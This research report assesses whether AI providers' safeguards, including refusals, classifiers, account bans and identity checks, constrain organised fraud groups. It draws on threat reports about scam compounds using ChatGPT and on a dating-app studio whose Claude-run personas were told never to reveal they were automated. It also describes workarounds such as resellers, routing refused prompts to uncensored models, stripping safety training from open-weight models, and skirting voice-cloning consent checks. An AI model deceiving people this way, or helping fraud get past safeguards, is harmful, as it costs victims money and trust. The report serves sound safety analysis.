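# Whether AI Providers' Safeguards Constrain Organised Fraud

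## What are provider-side safeguards, and what would count as constraining a fraud group?

Organised fraud is large-scale deception for money by groups that have staff, managers, quotas and suppliers. Many of these groups now use generative AI, which produces text, images or speech on request, to write and translate messages, clone voices, swap faces and forge documents. The companies that run the best-known models forbid such use and enforce the ban with provider-side safeguards. These are the measures that the company running a model takes itself, including refusing requests, monitoring use, banning accounts, limiting service to certain countries and checking customers' identities. It is easier to establish that these measures exist than to tell whether they reduce what a fraud group can do, because a group that loses one model can often turn to another model, a different tool or more staff.

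### How organised fraud works

People in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to scams in 2025, according to a United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimate reported by Reuters (McPherson, July 2026). Much of this fraud comes from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud strangers online. Southeast Asia is still the centre of the trade, but according to INTERPOL (2026), such compounds now exist worldwide and involve hundreds of thousands of people.

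For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, 115 of them low-level workers, and mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. In that division, 87% of the staff contacted strangers and built their trust, typing from playbooks under strict quotas. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. Once a target trusted the invented persona, the worker had to hand the conversation to a senior colleague. If this division is at all typical, most of the labour in such fraud is written conversation, which language models can produce.

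The groups also buy a good deal from outside. Workers told Gressel and colleagues about purchased identities for social media profiles, and one recalled that a copy of a fake investment website cost a little over $200. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, describes syndicates that sell fraud tools to other criminals. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found the same specialisation on Dread, a darknet discussion forum. It divided fraud into six stages (technical capability, stolen data, technique, forged identity, execution and the extraction of money) and found that 71.6% of about 50,000 users took part in only one. A group that already buys its inputs separately can presumably buy access to a model too.

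OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) divides a scam into three steps, called the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is outreach through a cold message or an advertisement. The zing is emotional pressure, using either enthusiasm or panic. In the sting, the scammer extracts money or valuable information. The main schemes differ mostly in how they carry out the zing.

In a romance-investment scam, an operator poses as a friend or lover for weeks, then introduces a fraudulent trading platform that displays invented profits, and finally demands fees before any withdrawal. A task scam starts with a job offer. The Decoder, a technology news site, described one in which recruiters promised more than five dollars for liking social media posts, made small payouts to build trust, and then asked for entrance fees or cryptocurrency. Gambling scams offer a bonus that expires unless the target pays a deposit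 to unlock it. In an impersonation scam, the scammer poses as a police officer and demands a fine for a serious crime the target never committed.

A single group may run several of these schemes at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that did. This makes the effect of safeguards harder to measure, because a group that finds one scheme more difficult can move its staff to another.

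### Closed and open-weight models

How much control a provider has depends first on how it releases the model. People can use a closed model only through a service run by the provider or a licensed partner, either by typing into an app or by having their software send requests through an API (an interface between programs). Each request passes through computers that the provider or its partner controls, so the operator can record it, refuse it or cut the customer off.

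With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own or rented computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer can stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, and by default does not observe how people use them. Users can also alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes safeguards on open-weight models as much easier to remove, for instance by further training that undoes the earlier safety training. The resulting model, which rarely refuses anything, is often called uncensored.

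The largest open-weight models, however, need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced groups. Many people also run open-weight models on a hosting company's machines instead of their own. The host knows which models its customers use, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts on some forms of monitoring.

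### Where each safeguard acts

A provider can first act against fraud at sign-up, by blocking accounts that look fraudulent, turning away customers from certain countries, or requiring a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies who the customer is. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists sign-up from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban. Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie only in a small number of cases where activity already looks fraudulent or abusive. Resellers are unauthorised middlemen who help customers get round sign-up checks by selling access through accounts or keys that the customer does not own.

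A provider can next intervene when the user sends a prompt, or request, to the model. It can run classifiers, which are automated screens that score text or accounts for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam, it can trigger extra instructions that change how the model responds.

Some safeguards apply when the model responds. Developers train models to decline requests for fraudulent content, and in a narrow set of cases Anthropic can also stop a response entirely. Users try to get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Much fraud hardly requires jailbreaks, because a model has no reason to refuse a request such as translating a friendly message.

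Account measures range from warnings to termination and depend on patterns across many conversations. Afterwards, investigators try to identify who was behind the accounts, and the company adjusts its classifiers and may share what it learned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists governments, partners and the public as recipients. The public receives this information through threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse that it found and acted on.

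Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model, because the others require an intermediary between the user and the model.

### What "constraining" a group could mean

A safeguard can affect a fraud group in at least five ways. It can stop the group from using the model, temporarily or permanently. It can make the group spend money on new accounts and hardware, or staff time on workarounds. It can delay the group's work. It can lower the quality of that work, if translations become clumsier or personas less convincing and fewer targets respond. It can also provide intelligence, when traces of misuse help police or other companies to act.

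Unlike the others, the fifth effect reaches the group through a third party. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian operation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI afterwards shared signals with industry partners and authorities. If WhatsApp then closes the accounts the group uses to reach its targets, that may be the most useful result of the ChatGPT ban, even if the group replaced ChatGPT within the hour. The companies largely decide how often this happens. According to *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), a comparison of six US firms' policies, US law permits emergency disclosure to the authorities but does not require it. Governments also make few requests for data, at least to Anthropic, which in the second half of 2025 received two for the content of conversations and 20 for other customer data, for crimes of every kind.

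Displacement, the group's move to another supplier, does not by itself count as a constraint. If a group leaves one provider and does the same work at the same price through another, the first provider has less fraud on its service, but the victims are no better off. They may be slightly worse off if the group moves to a model on its own computers, because it then leaves no record with any provider, which ends that source of intelligence. Displacement does matter when it makes the group's work harder or more expensive, and a study should measure that added difficulty or expense.

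### The substitution test

The effect of a ban on a group is therefore the difference between its output with the banned model and its output with the best substitute, plus the cost and delay of switching. Output here means money taken from victims or, where that figure is unknown, a proxy such as the number of conversations the group can keep going. A substitute can be another closed model, an open-weight model, an ordinary translation tool, human labour, or the same model reached through a new account or a reseller. The same test also applies to refusals and identity checks.

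The substitution test borrows from an older argument about open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging such models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including studies of targeted phishing emails and voice-cloning scams, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of the marginal standard, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight over closed models as unclear. The substitution test applies the same comparison to what a group loses when a model is no longer available.

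A hypothetical case shows how the test works and why counting banned accounts cannot replace it. Two groups each take $100,000 a week from victims with the help of the same closed model, and the provider bans both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 500 | 5 |
| Best substitute | The same model, through a reseller | A weaker model, after rebuilding its software |
| Time to switch | Same day | Two weeks |
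| Weekly takings while switching | No interruption | $50,000 |
| Weekly takings afterwards | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of switching | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Total loss over ten weeks | $2,500 | $270,000 |

Group B loses $50,000 in each of the two weeks it spends switching and $20,000 in each of the next eight, and pays $10,000 for the rebuilding. Its five accounts are only 1% of those banned, but banning them produces nearly all of the effect. The number of bans can also rise because the safeguard is failing. If the provider bans Group A's replacement accounts every week and the group buys 500 more each time, the total reaches 5,000 bans over ten weeks, which costs the group $25,000, or 2.5% of its takings.

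Real ban counts also combine all kinds of violations. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, with no separate number for fraud.

The test also sets a ceiling on a group's long-run loss from a ban. The group can always work without AI, so it cannot lose more than its uplift, meaning what it achieves with AI beyond what it would achieve without it. Suppose Group B could take $70,000 a week with scripts and human translators. Losing access to every AI model would then cost it at most $30,000 a week once it had adjusted, compared with the $20,000 a week it already loses by falling back on the weaker model.

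No one has published a full calculation of this kind for an AI ban. The nearest equivalent is *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of police seizures of websites that rent out DDoS attacks. These attacks knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. In December 2022 police seized 49 web domains. Over half of the sites returned within a median of one day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for around six weeks at most. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023, but all of those sites came back, and the seizures had little visible impact on attacks. The percentages should not be applied to AI bans, because the police removed sellers, whose customers then had to find the new addresses, whereas an AI provider removes buyers, who already know where to buy access. Still, the study measured the harmful activity itself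 before and after the seizures, which a count of bans does not measure.

### What each kind of source can show

Nobody has data that good on AI and fraud, so the evidence has to come from sources that each cover a part. Providers can read what their own users typed, which is more direct evidence than most investigators get, but they can't see what those users do after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that malicious activity is rarely limited to one platform and that some actors use several AI models at different points in their work. When an account goes quiet, the provider cannot tell whether the group gave up or moved to another provider.

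Studies of criminal forums can follow people across suppliers through what they recommend and complain about. However, these studies record only what people say, and the people posting may not be the people in the scam compounds. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and messages and found encouraging signs that safeguards have real effects, but they say they studied the cybercrime underground, not serious organised crime groups. Sundriyal and colleagues could not say whether AI is nearly absent from discussions of the later stages of fraud because operators rarely use it there or because they are unwilling to discuss it in semi-public spaces.

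Interviews provide direct accounts of the compounds, but mostly from people who have got out and know only what happened before they left. Experiments can compare tools under equal conditions, using volunteers in place of victims. Court and police files can show what was on a suspect's computer, but only if police have caught the suspect. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05% of those behind romance-investment scams are caught. INTERPOL notes that the leaders hide behind intermediaries and shell companies and remain hard to identify even after police shut a centre down.

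## Which text models do organised fraud groups use, and for what work?

Nearly all the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have each described fraud groups they found among their own users. These groups used the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude products, mostly for translation, message writing and office work. The biggest exception is a Chinese app studio that used Claude to conduct most of its conversations.

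### Scam centres and ChatGPT

OpenAI published its first fraud case in February 2025, about a newly established romance scam in Cambodia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the operators often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and approached them by replying to their social media posts about golf. They used ChatGPT to write some of the messages.

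The next case, in June 2025, was the task scam that offered more than five dollars for a single social media like. OpenAI named it Wrong Number. The operators wrote in Chinese, probably from Cambodia, and most of their requests were for translation. They typically had ChatGPT translate a target's message into Chinese, then their own reply into English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole. Less often, they had it write the cold messages advertising the jobs. An OpenAI investigator received one of these by text, which let the company see how the scam worked outside ChatGPT. Recipients moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The first messages on those apps did not appear to come from ChatGPT. They were stock text that would suit any target, so the operators had little use for a model at that point.

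OpenAI banned the accounts but could not measure how many people the scam had reached. Some of the supposed employees were demanding refunds, so at least a few had paid. Others, who seemed genuine, were defending the companies on social media.

In October 2025 OpenAI described several more networks, which it traced to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Groups in Cambodia and Nigeria posed as investment firms and used ChatGPT for correspondence, website text and basic research. One Cambodian group had it write detailed biographies for invented investment experts, then pasted in what looked like targets' messages and asked for replies in character. Another sent bulk texts to American numbers, inviting people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts were already discussing investments. The scammers had written every account's messages, including those of the expert and the hesitant beginners,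 and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to produce fraudulent content. Its staff also used it to organise schedules, draft announcements, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage financial accounts. Some asked it about the criminal penalties for online scamming. OpenAI gave no figures for the size of these networks or their victims' losses.

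In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a fake dating agency that it called Date Bait. It is the best documented of the Cambodian operations because its staff ran so much of the business through ChatGPT. The group advertised a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men, choosing ad keywords such as golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted and then sent him to Telegram. There the group used both human operators working with ChatGPT and automated replies through OpenAI's API.

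The receptionist then handed the man to a "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete paid "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit. The last and largest demand, which the staff called the "kill", was for an invented settlement or verification deposit. In one letter, they asked for 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200. (OpenAI's caption gives $12,000, apparently a slip.) Once a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him and marked the case closed.

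Staff also used the same accounts to manage the operation. Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers. Staff asked it to help connect their software to OpenAI's API and to analyse financial accounts. One user asked for tax advice and gave "scammer" as an occupation. Staff also generated daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill value".

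OpenAI thinks the group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' inputs suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. It banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

A second Cambodian network in the February 2026 report, False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It set up at least six fake law firms that offered to recover the losses, then demanded upfront fees. Translation was again the most common request, often with an instruction to reply in American English or in the style of a lawyer. The case is better corroborated than most because the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms have issued public warnings about the scam.

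OpenAI's next threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), covers two Chinese influence operations but no fraud. A month later, the company published the case of the Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes at the same time. The network was probably based in or around Poipet, a town on the Thai border.

The Poipet group also used ChatGPT to manage its workers. OpenAI found users keeping records of workers' debts, salary deductions, loan repayments and disciplinary fines. They made social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits, and translated discussions of visa overstays and recruitment bonuses. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish the circumstances of any particular worker, but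 compounds commonly use debt to hold people. If some of these workers were captive, the group was using ChatGPT to control them as well as to deceive its targets. Judging by the scammers' messages, the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some users mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm those losses.

### Romance scams built on Claude

Anthropic has published fewer fraud cases, and they involve more software. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that sold AI assistance to romance scammers. Anthropic found the bot through a lead from an independent researcher. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, and its service messages were mainly in Chinese, though it was set up for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Customers could choose among several companies' models. The operator recommended Claude,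 advertised as the "high EQ model", for emotionally intelligent replies and offered other models for generating profile pictures. A scammer might, for instance, ask the bot to write a compliment for a potential victim.

Anthropic did not report how many of the users were working scammers, what they earned or what happened to the bot. A scammer who uses such a bot needs no account with Anthropic, so Anthropic has no individual account to ban. It can cut off the bot's operator, but the operator can keep selling access to the other models.

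By April 2026 a different operator, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls GTG-15001, was running most of its conversations without a human scammer. It was a China-based app studio with employees and freelancers, and Anthropic reported none of the signs of forced labour that OpenAI found in Poipet, so the case is weak evidence of what scam compounds do. It is still the clearest published example of what a fraudulent business can now automate.

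The studio used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised to American users as fully human. About three in four profiles that users saw were AI personas run by Claude. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages in that time, or almost 170,000 a day. If a human worker can send 500 messages a day (an assumption, not Anthropic's figure), the same volume would take about 340 people, more than the whole Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped.

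The studio charged for conversation through a quota that matching and messaging used up and that users refilled with in-app coins. It could earn a little from anyone who kept talking, whereas a romance-investment scam depends on a few large payments. Anthropic did not publish the studio's revenue or any estimate of what users lost, so the figures measure the studio's activity but not the harm to users.

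Claude was instructed to deflect requests for photos or video calls, to move each conversation through a fixed sequence of stages, and never to disclose that a persona was automated. The studio's own software generated fake likes and profile visitors, played pre-recorded video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The requests sent to Claude got through largely because they looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

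The remaining quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid per message, video call or social media follow. They appeared live on video and followed users back from real accounts, which Claude could not do, to convince sceptical users that the app was genuine. They hardly had to write anything, because a small model from another company suggested three replies for them to choose from. The reply they tapped replaced the one Claude would have sent. The small model also scored the attractiveness of faces and moderated photos and voice recordings. An image-editing model generated the avatars.

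In the Cambodian cases, people ran the scam and used a model to improve their writing or to write in another language. At the studio, Claude handled the conversation, and the company hired people mainly to prove that a real person was there.

Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio, including those of individual employees and throwaway organisations. The studio had got most of its access through resellers. Anthropic also shared its findings with the other AI companies involved and with Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps. It did not say how it had found the studio or whether the apps kept running after the bans.

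### Card shops and false employees

Some criminals use models to write the software that other fraudsters depend on. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a Spanish-speaking operator who used Claude Code, its programming tool, to maintain an invitation-only service that checked and resold stolen credit cards. Another built parts of a service selling synthetic identities, and a third used Claude to sort data stolen from people's computers into profiles of potential victims. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic said that a French-speaking operator with suspected links to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, was developing a shop for stolen payment cards.

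In these cases the provider acts against a seller, as the police did when they seized the DDoS sites. But a card shop that Claude helped to write keeps working after Anthropic closes the account of its operator, who loses only help with repairs and new features. The dating-app studio needed a model for every message it sent, so a ban would interrupt its business immediately, at least until it found another way to access one.

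North Korean groups place IT workers in remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false identities to earn money for the state. In June 2025 OpenAI described operators who automated writing résumés tailored to particular job advertisements, while people who were probably their contractors used ChatGPT to answer application questions and complete coding assignments. Anthropic found that most of the workers' activity on Claude was for the job itself, with 61% front-end development (the parts of websites and apps that users see) and 26% general programming. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns AI Is Accelerating Phishing, Malware, and Identity Fraud* summarises similar findings from Microsoft, which names two North Korean groups, Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet.

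Anthropic said these workers appeared unable to perform basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without AI. If so, a ban would hurt them far more than it would hurt a compound that uses ChatGPT to translate, because they would struggle to keep their jobs without an AI model. They also have state backing, so they are a poor guide to ordinary fraud groups.

Google and Microsoft have apparently published no comparable account of how a fraud group used their AI assistants, Gemini and Copilot, to scam the public. The summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) lists six developments, which concern hacking, influence operations and illicit access to models. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* covers organised fraud, including groups that impersonate the police in countries such as Oman, Singapore and India, but the abuse it describes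 there is the bulk registration of Google accounts.

Microsoft helped Indian police act against a ring that had posed as Microsoft to defraud older people in Japan (Microsoft, 2025). In May 2025 officers raided 19 locations, arrested six people and shut down two call centres. Neowin's headline, *Microsoft, Indian police bust AI-powered tech support scam ring targeting elderly*, describes the ring as AI-powered but doesn't name a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Thwarts $4bn in Fraud Attempts* reports that Microsoft blocked $4bn in fraud attempts in a year and warned that scammers could now set up fake shops in minutes instead of days or weeks. That total covers fraud with and without AI, and it doesn't show which models the scammers used.

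### Ordinary work and several suppliers

Most of the published cases have some trace outside the provider's own records, but none has a verified figure for total losses.

| Case | Models | Reported scale | Trace outside the provider's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong Number, June 2025 | ChatGPT | Unknown | A text message to an investigator; public complaints about the supposed employers |
| Telegram romance bot, August 2025 | Claude and others | Over 10,000 monthly users | A lead from an independent researcher |
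| Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria networks, October 2025 | ChatGPT | Unknown | Messages to an investigator; WhatsApp's removal of investment groups |
| Date Bait, February 2026 | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Probably hundreds of victims a month | Advertisements on social media |
| False Witness, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Unknown | Warnings from the FBI and a law firm |
| Poipet, July 2026 | ChatGPT | Possibly hundreds of targets | A lead from WhatsApp |
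| GTG-15001, September 2026 | Claude and at least two others | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | The apps themselves |

Nearly all the ChatGPT cases involve translation. The managers often write Chinese, the workers may speak another language and the targets a third, so a compound needs translation among its staff as well as with its victims. OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to scale up or speed up existing methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported something similar about the hackers and propagandists it tracks, who most often use models for the same research and troubleshooting as ordinary users.

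This affects the substitution test in two ways. First, translation is among the easiest functions to replace, because ordinary translation software has existed for years, so losing ChatGPT may do little to a scam compound beyond making its wording clumsier. Second, and in the provider's favour, a group that does its office work in ChatGPT reveals its staff structure, victim lists and internal prices to OpenAI, which a group using a translation app would not. OpenAI made this point about the North Korean job applicants, who it said had become both more efficient and more exposed by using AI at every step.

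Two of the seven cases involve several companies' models at once, which OpenAI was already seeing more often among malicious users in October 2025. For example, one Chinese-language phishing and malware group used ChatGPT to look into further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model. Groups probably combine models because a cheap small model is good enough to suggest three short replies, and a text model may be unable to edit photographs.

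When a fraud group divides its work among several providers' models, a ban by one provider can remove only part of the operation. If only the company behind the studio's image-editing model had acted, the studio would have needed a new source of avatars, but its 4,700 personas would have kept talking. Anthropic's ban affected the most valuable function, but the studio already knew how to buy from several suppliers and connect their models to its own software, so it could probably switch faster than a business that had only ever used ChatGPT in a browser. Anthropic told the other companies about the studio because each of them could see only its own part of the operation.

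### The groups that threat reports leave out

OpenAI can find only people who use its models, and Anthropic only people who use Claude, so these cases don't show that fraud groups prefer mainstream closed models. The two companies' reports would look much the same whether nine in ten compounds used closed models or one in ten.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Routine cases are probably far more numerous. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times more often than others used it to commit them. That implies at least several hundred thousand fraudulent uses a month, though OpenAI did not explain what it counted as a use. By then it had publicly reported on just over 40 networks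 in 20 months, for all kinds of misuse.

The reports probably also over-represent careless users. Someone who gives "scammer" as an occupation, or uses the same account to allocate dormitory beds and write love letters, is easier to catch than someone who submits one innocuous sentence at a time. Careful groups may use closed models just as heavily but appear in the reports less often.

The list of tasks is also biased. If a model refuses the most openly criminal requests, users will take them elsewhere, and the provider will mainly see the requests its model did not refuse. Anthropic documented a case outside fraud, in which developers working around its regional restrictions built an AI platform for life scientists that sent a competitor's model the prompts that Claude would refuse. A fraud group could do the same by hand, using ChatGPT for translation and an uncensored model for threats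 or sexual blackmail, so OpenAI's records of the group would show mostly translation.

Groups that run open-weight models on their own computers are almost entirely missing from threat reports. When such models do appear, it is usually because the operator also used a closed model for something else. Anthropic learned of a surveillance platform in Mali that runs on local models because a consultant had used Claude to write the software, and Anthropic acknowledged that closing his account did not affect the finished product. OpenAI learned that Chinese operators were using locally run models for harassment and propaganda because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had edited progress reports in ChatGPT. Neither case involves fraud, and a fraud group with no closed-model account could not be discovered this way.

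Such groups may still be uncommon. The two Chinese influence operations in the June 2026 report used ChatGPT, even though Chinese strategy for this kind of work emphasises locally run Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why. People with an alternative sometimes still choose the mainstream product, perhaps because it is better or because they already know how to use it. The threat reports establish that some fraud compounds rely on closed models for daily work, but not what share do.

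## Where do fraud groups get cloned voices, swapped faces and forged images?

Fraud groups that swap faces on video calls usually leave no record with any AI company, whereas those that write their messages in ChatGPT leave one with OpenAI. The best-documented face-swapping software for scam compounds runs on the buyer's own computer, and its makers seem to have assembled much of it from free components. Cloned voices and still images come from a wider mix of suppliers, including ordinary subscription services that could check their customers far more carefully than they do.

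### Cloned voices

Voice-cloning software uses a speech model trained on recordings of many people. Given a short sample of a new voice, it can read any typed text aloud in that voice. *Transnational Organized Crime and the Convergence of Cyber-Enabled Fraud, Underground Banking* (2024), by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives the example of VALL-E, a model whose code Microsoft chose not to release. VALL-E needs three seconds of audio and also reproduces the speaker's emotional tone. Commercial services run the model on their own servers, so the customer needs only a browser and a voice sample. According to NBC Miami, the sample can come from a TikTok or YouTube video.

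In 2023 Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel about a call from what sounded like his son. The caller was in tears and said he was in jail after a car accident with a pregnant woman. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) recounts that Schildhorn was told to wire money to a man posing as his son's lawyer, but his real son rang before he sent anything. The imitation probably had to last only long enough to frighten him, since an accomplice could do the rest in his own voice. Cases like this don't identify a supplier, because the target can't tell which software produced the voice.

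Product tests at least show what the suppliers allow. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises an assessment by Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, in March 2025. According to IT Brew (2025), Consumer Reports researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them proceed once they ticked a box saying they had the right to use the voice. Resemble AI asked for a live recording instead of an uploaded file, but the researchers easily got round this. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which NBC Miami describes as difficult to fake without a clone from another service.

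Descript's check was the strictest of the six, but anyone it stopped could go to one of the four companies that only required users to tick a box.

Most of the companies also knew little about their customers. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for only a name and an email address, Claburn reported in The Register. ElevenLabs charged a fee to create a clone and had partnered with Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. A payment leaves a better trail than an email address, though not necessarily a good one. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) describes a company that supplied software to scam compounds and also offered virtual payment cards, several at a time.

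The Consumer Reports study had a small sample, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on companies' self-reports and that not all companies replied. The study tested whether someone could misuse these services, not whether fraud groups do.

At least one of the companies, Speechify, has since changed its procedure. When students at UCLA's law school tested it for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), it asked users to read out a script as well as tick the box. However, it didn't check that the speaker had read the script, and users could skip the step by uploading a file. Signing up still required only an email address.

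The students then gave Speechify four scripts of the sort a scammer would use, and it voiced all of them: a demand for an unpaid delivery fee, a threat of criminal charges against a taxpayer, an order to an employee to buy gift cards for the boss, and a plea to a grandmother for $5,000 in bail. It also used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to recreate the message from a fake robocall that had told New Hampshire voters to skip the state's 2024 primary. The cheapest plan with voice cloning cost $19 a month, billed annually at $228. The complaint was written to persuade regulators to act, but anyone with an account could repeat these tests.

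A classifier could catch the bail script much more easily than most of what scam compounds type into ChatGPT, because few people have an innocent reason to make a stranger's voice plead for bail money. The company running the voice model receives both the script and the voice sample, so it could screen for such combinations. Consumer Reports asked for less, recommending that companies require a unique spoken consent statement and add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect, to the audio they generate.

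Stricter checks would not cover open-weight voice models, which people can download and run without ticking a box, reading a statement or showing anyone the script. Fraud groups can also buy voice tools instead of installing a model themselves. UNODC found that by October 2024 vendors of face-swapping software had begun to add voice-swapping to their packages, and Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud* describes voice-changing tools on sale to criminals alongside stolen personal data and social media accounts. It is unclear which models these packages contain. Stricter checks at ElevenLabs or Speechify would probably hinder a lone scammer with a browser more than a compound that already buys its software from such vendors.

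### Swapped faces on live video

Live face-swapping software finds the performer's face in each frame of webcam video, maps the position of the eyes, mouth and jaw, and replaces the features with another person's in the same expression. It then passes the altered video to WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams as if it came from an ordinary camera. It has to process many frames a second, so it needs a fast graphics card.

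By October 2024 UNODC had identified more than ten vendors offering such software to fraud groups in Southeast Asia, mainly through Telegram. Some promised to install it on the customer's premises the same day. Mentions of deepfakes in the criminal marketplaces and forums that UNODC monitored rose by more than 600% between February and July 2024, though this figure measures advertising and discussion rather than use. DL News reports that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found dozens of vendors selling generative AI tools for scams on one marketplace, Huione Guarantee, including one that offered face-changing services for $200.

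The best documented vendor is Haotian AI. For 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’*, a reporter bought its software and joined a Teams call on which another man appeared with the reporter's face. ChongLuaDao, a Vietnamese anti-scam nonprofit that had given 404 Media some of the evidence, republished the investigation as *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026).

Haotian AI charged $1,998 for a year's licence and $498 for each custom face, payable in cryptocurrency. The software needed a computer roughly equivalent to a good gaming PC, with an Nvidia 4080 SUPER graphics card. The sellers asked buyers for screenshots proving they had this hardware, and a technician then installed the software remotely within minutes. The sellers needed three to eight clear photographs to create a custom face, and finished it the same day. It is easy to find such photographs of anyone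 with a public profile. In 2024 Thai police warned that scammers had used an image of a real officer, who ran a popular social media page, to make video calls in her likeness.

Neither the price nor the hardware requirements would deter an established group. The licence and one face together cost $2,496. If the Date Bait staff wrote truthfully of taking thousands of dollars a day, they could have paid for both in a day or so. US sanctions cover some of the computer components these vendors specify, but Recorded Future found that suitable graphics cards were widely available through informal channels.

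In 404 Media's test, the quality was terrible with the first stand-in, a man of a different build sitting in a dim hotel room. It was good enough to deceive people with the second, whose face was a closer match, even from a gaming laptop on a café's public Wi-Fi. The image still warped when he spread his fingers in front of his face.

UNODC reported in 2024 that fraud groups in the region still preferred human "models", people hired to appear on video calls, because live face-swapping was not good enough. Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI, The Scammers AI Service, Launches Free Face Swap Robot* (2025) reports that the two methods had merged by July 2025, with hired "AI models" using Haotian's software to take on the face the victim expected to see. This fits 404 Media's test, since Haotian's staff advised using a performer whose face shape resembled the target's.

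A group with this software can have one human model play several personas, including people whose photographs it has stolen, but it still needs somebody suitable in front of the camera. UNODC said in its July 2026 assessment, quoted by Biometric Update, that generative AI has dramatically reduced both the technical barriers to sophisticated fraud and the workforce it requires. For live video, the claim about technical barriers is better supported than the claim about workforce.

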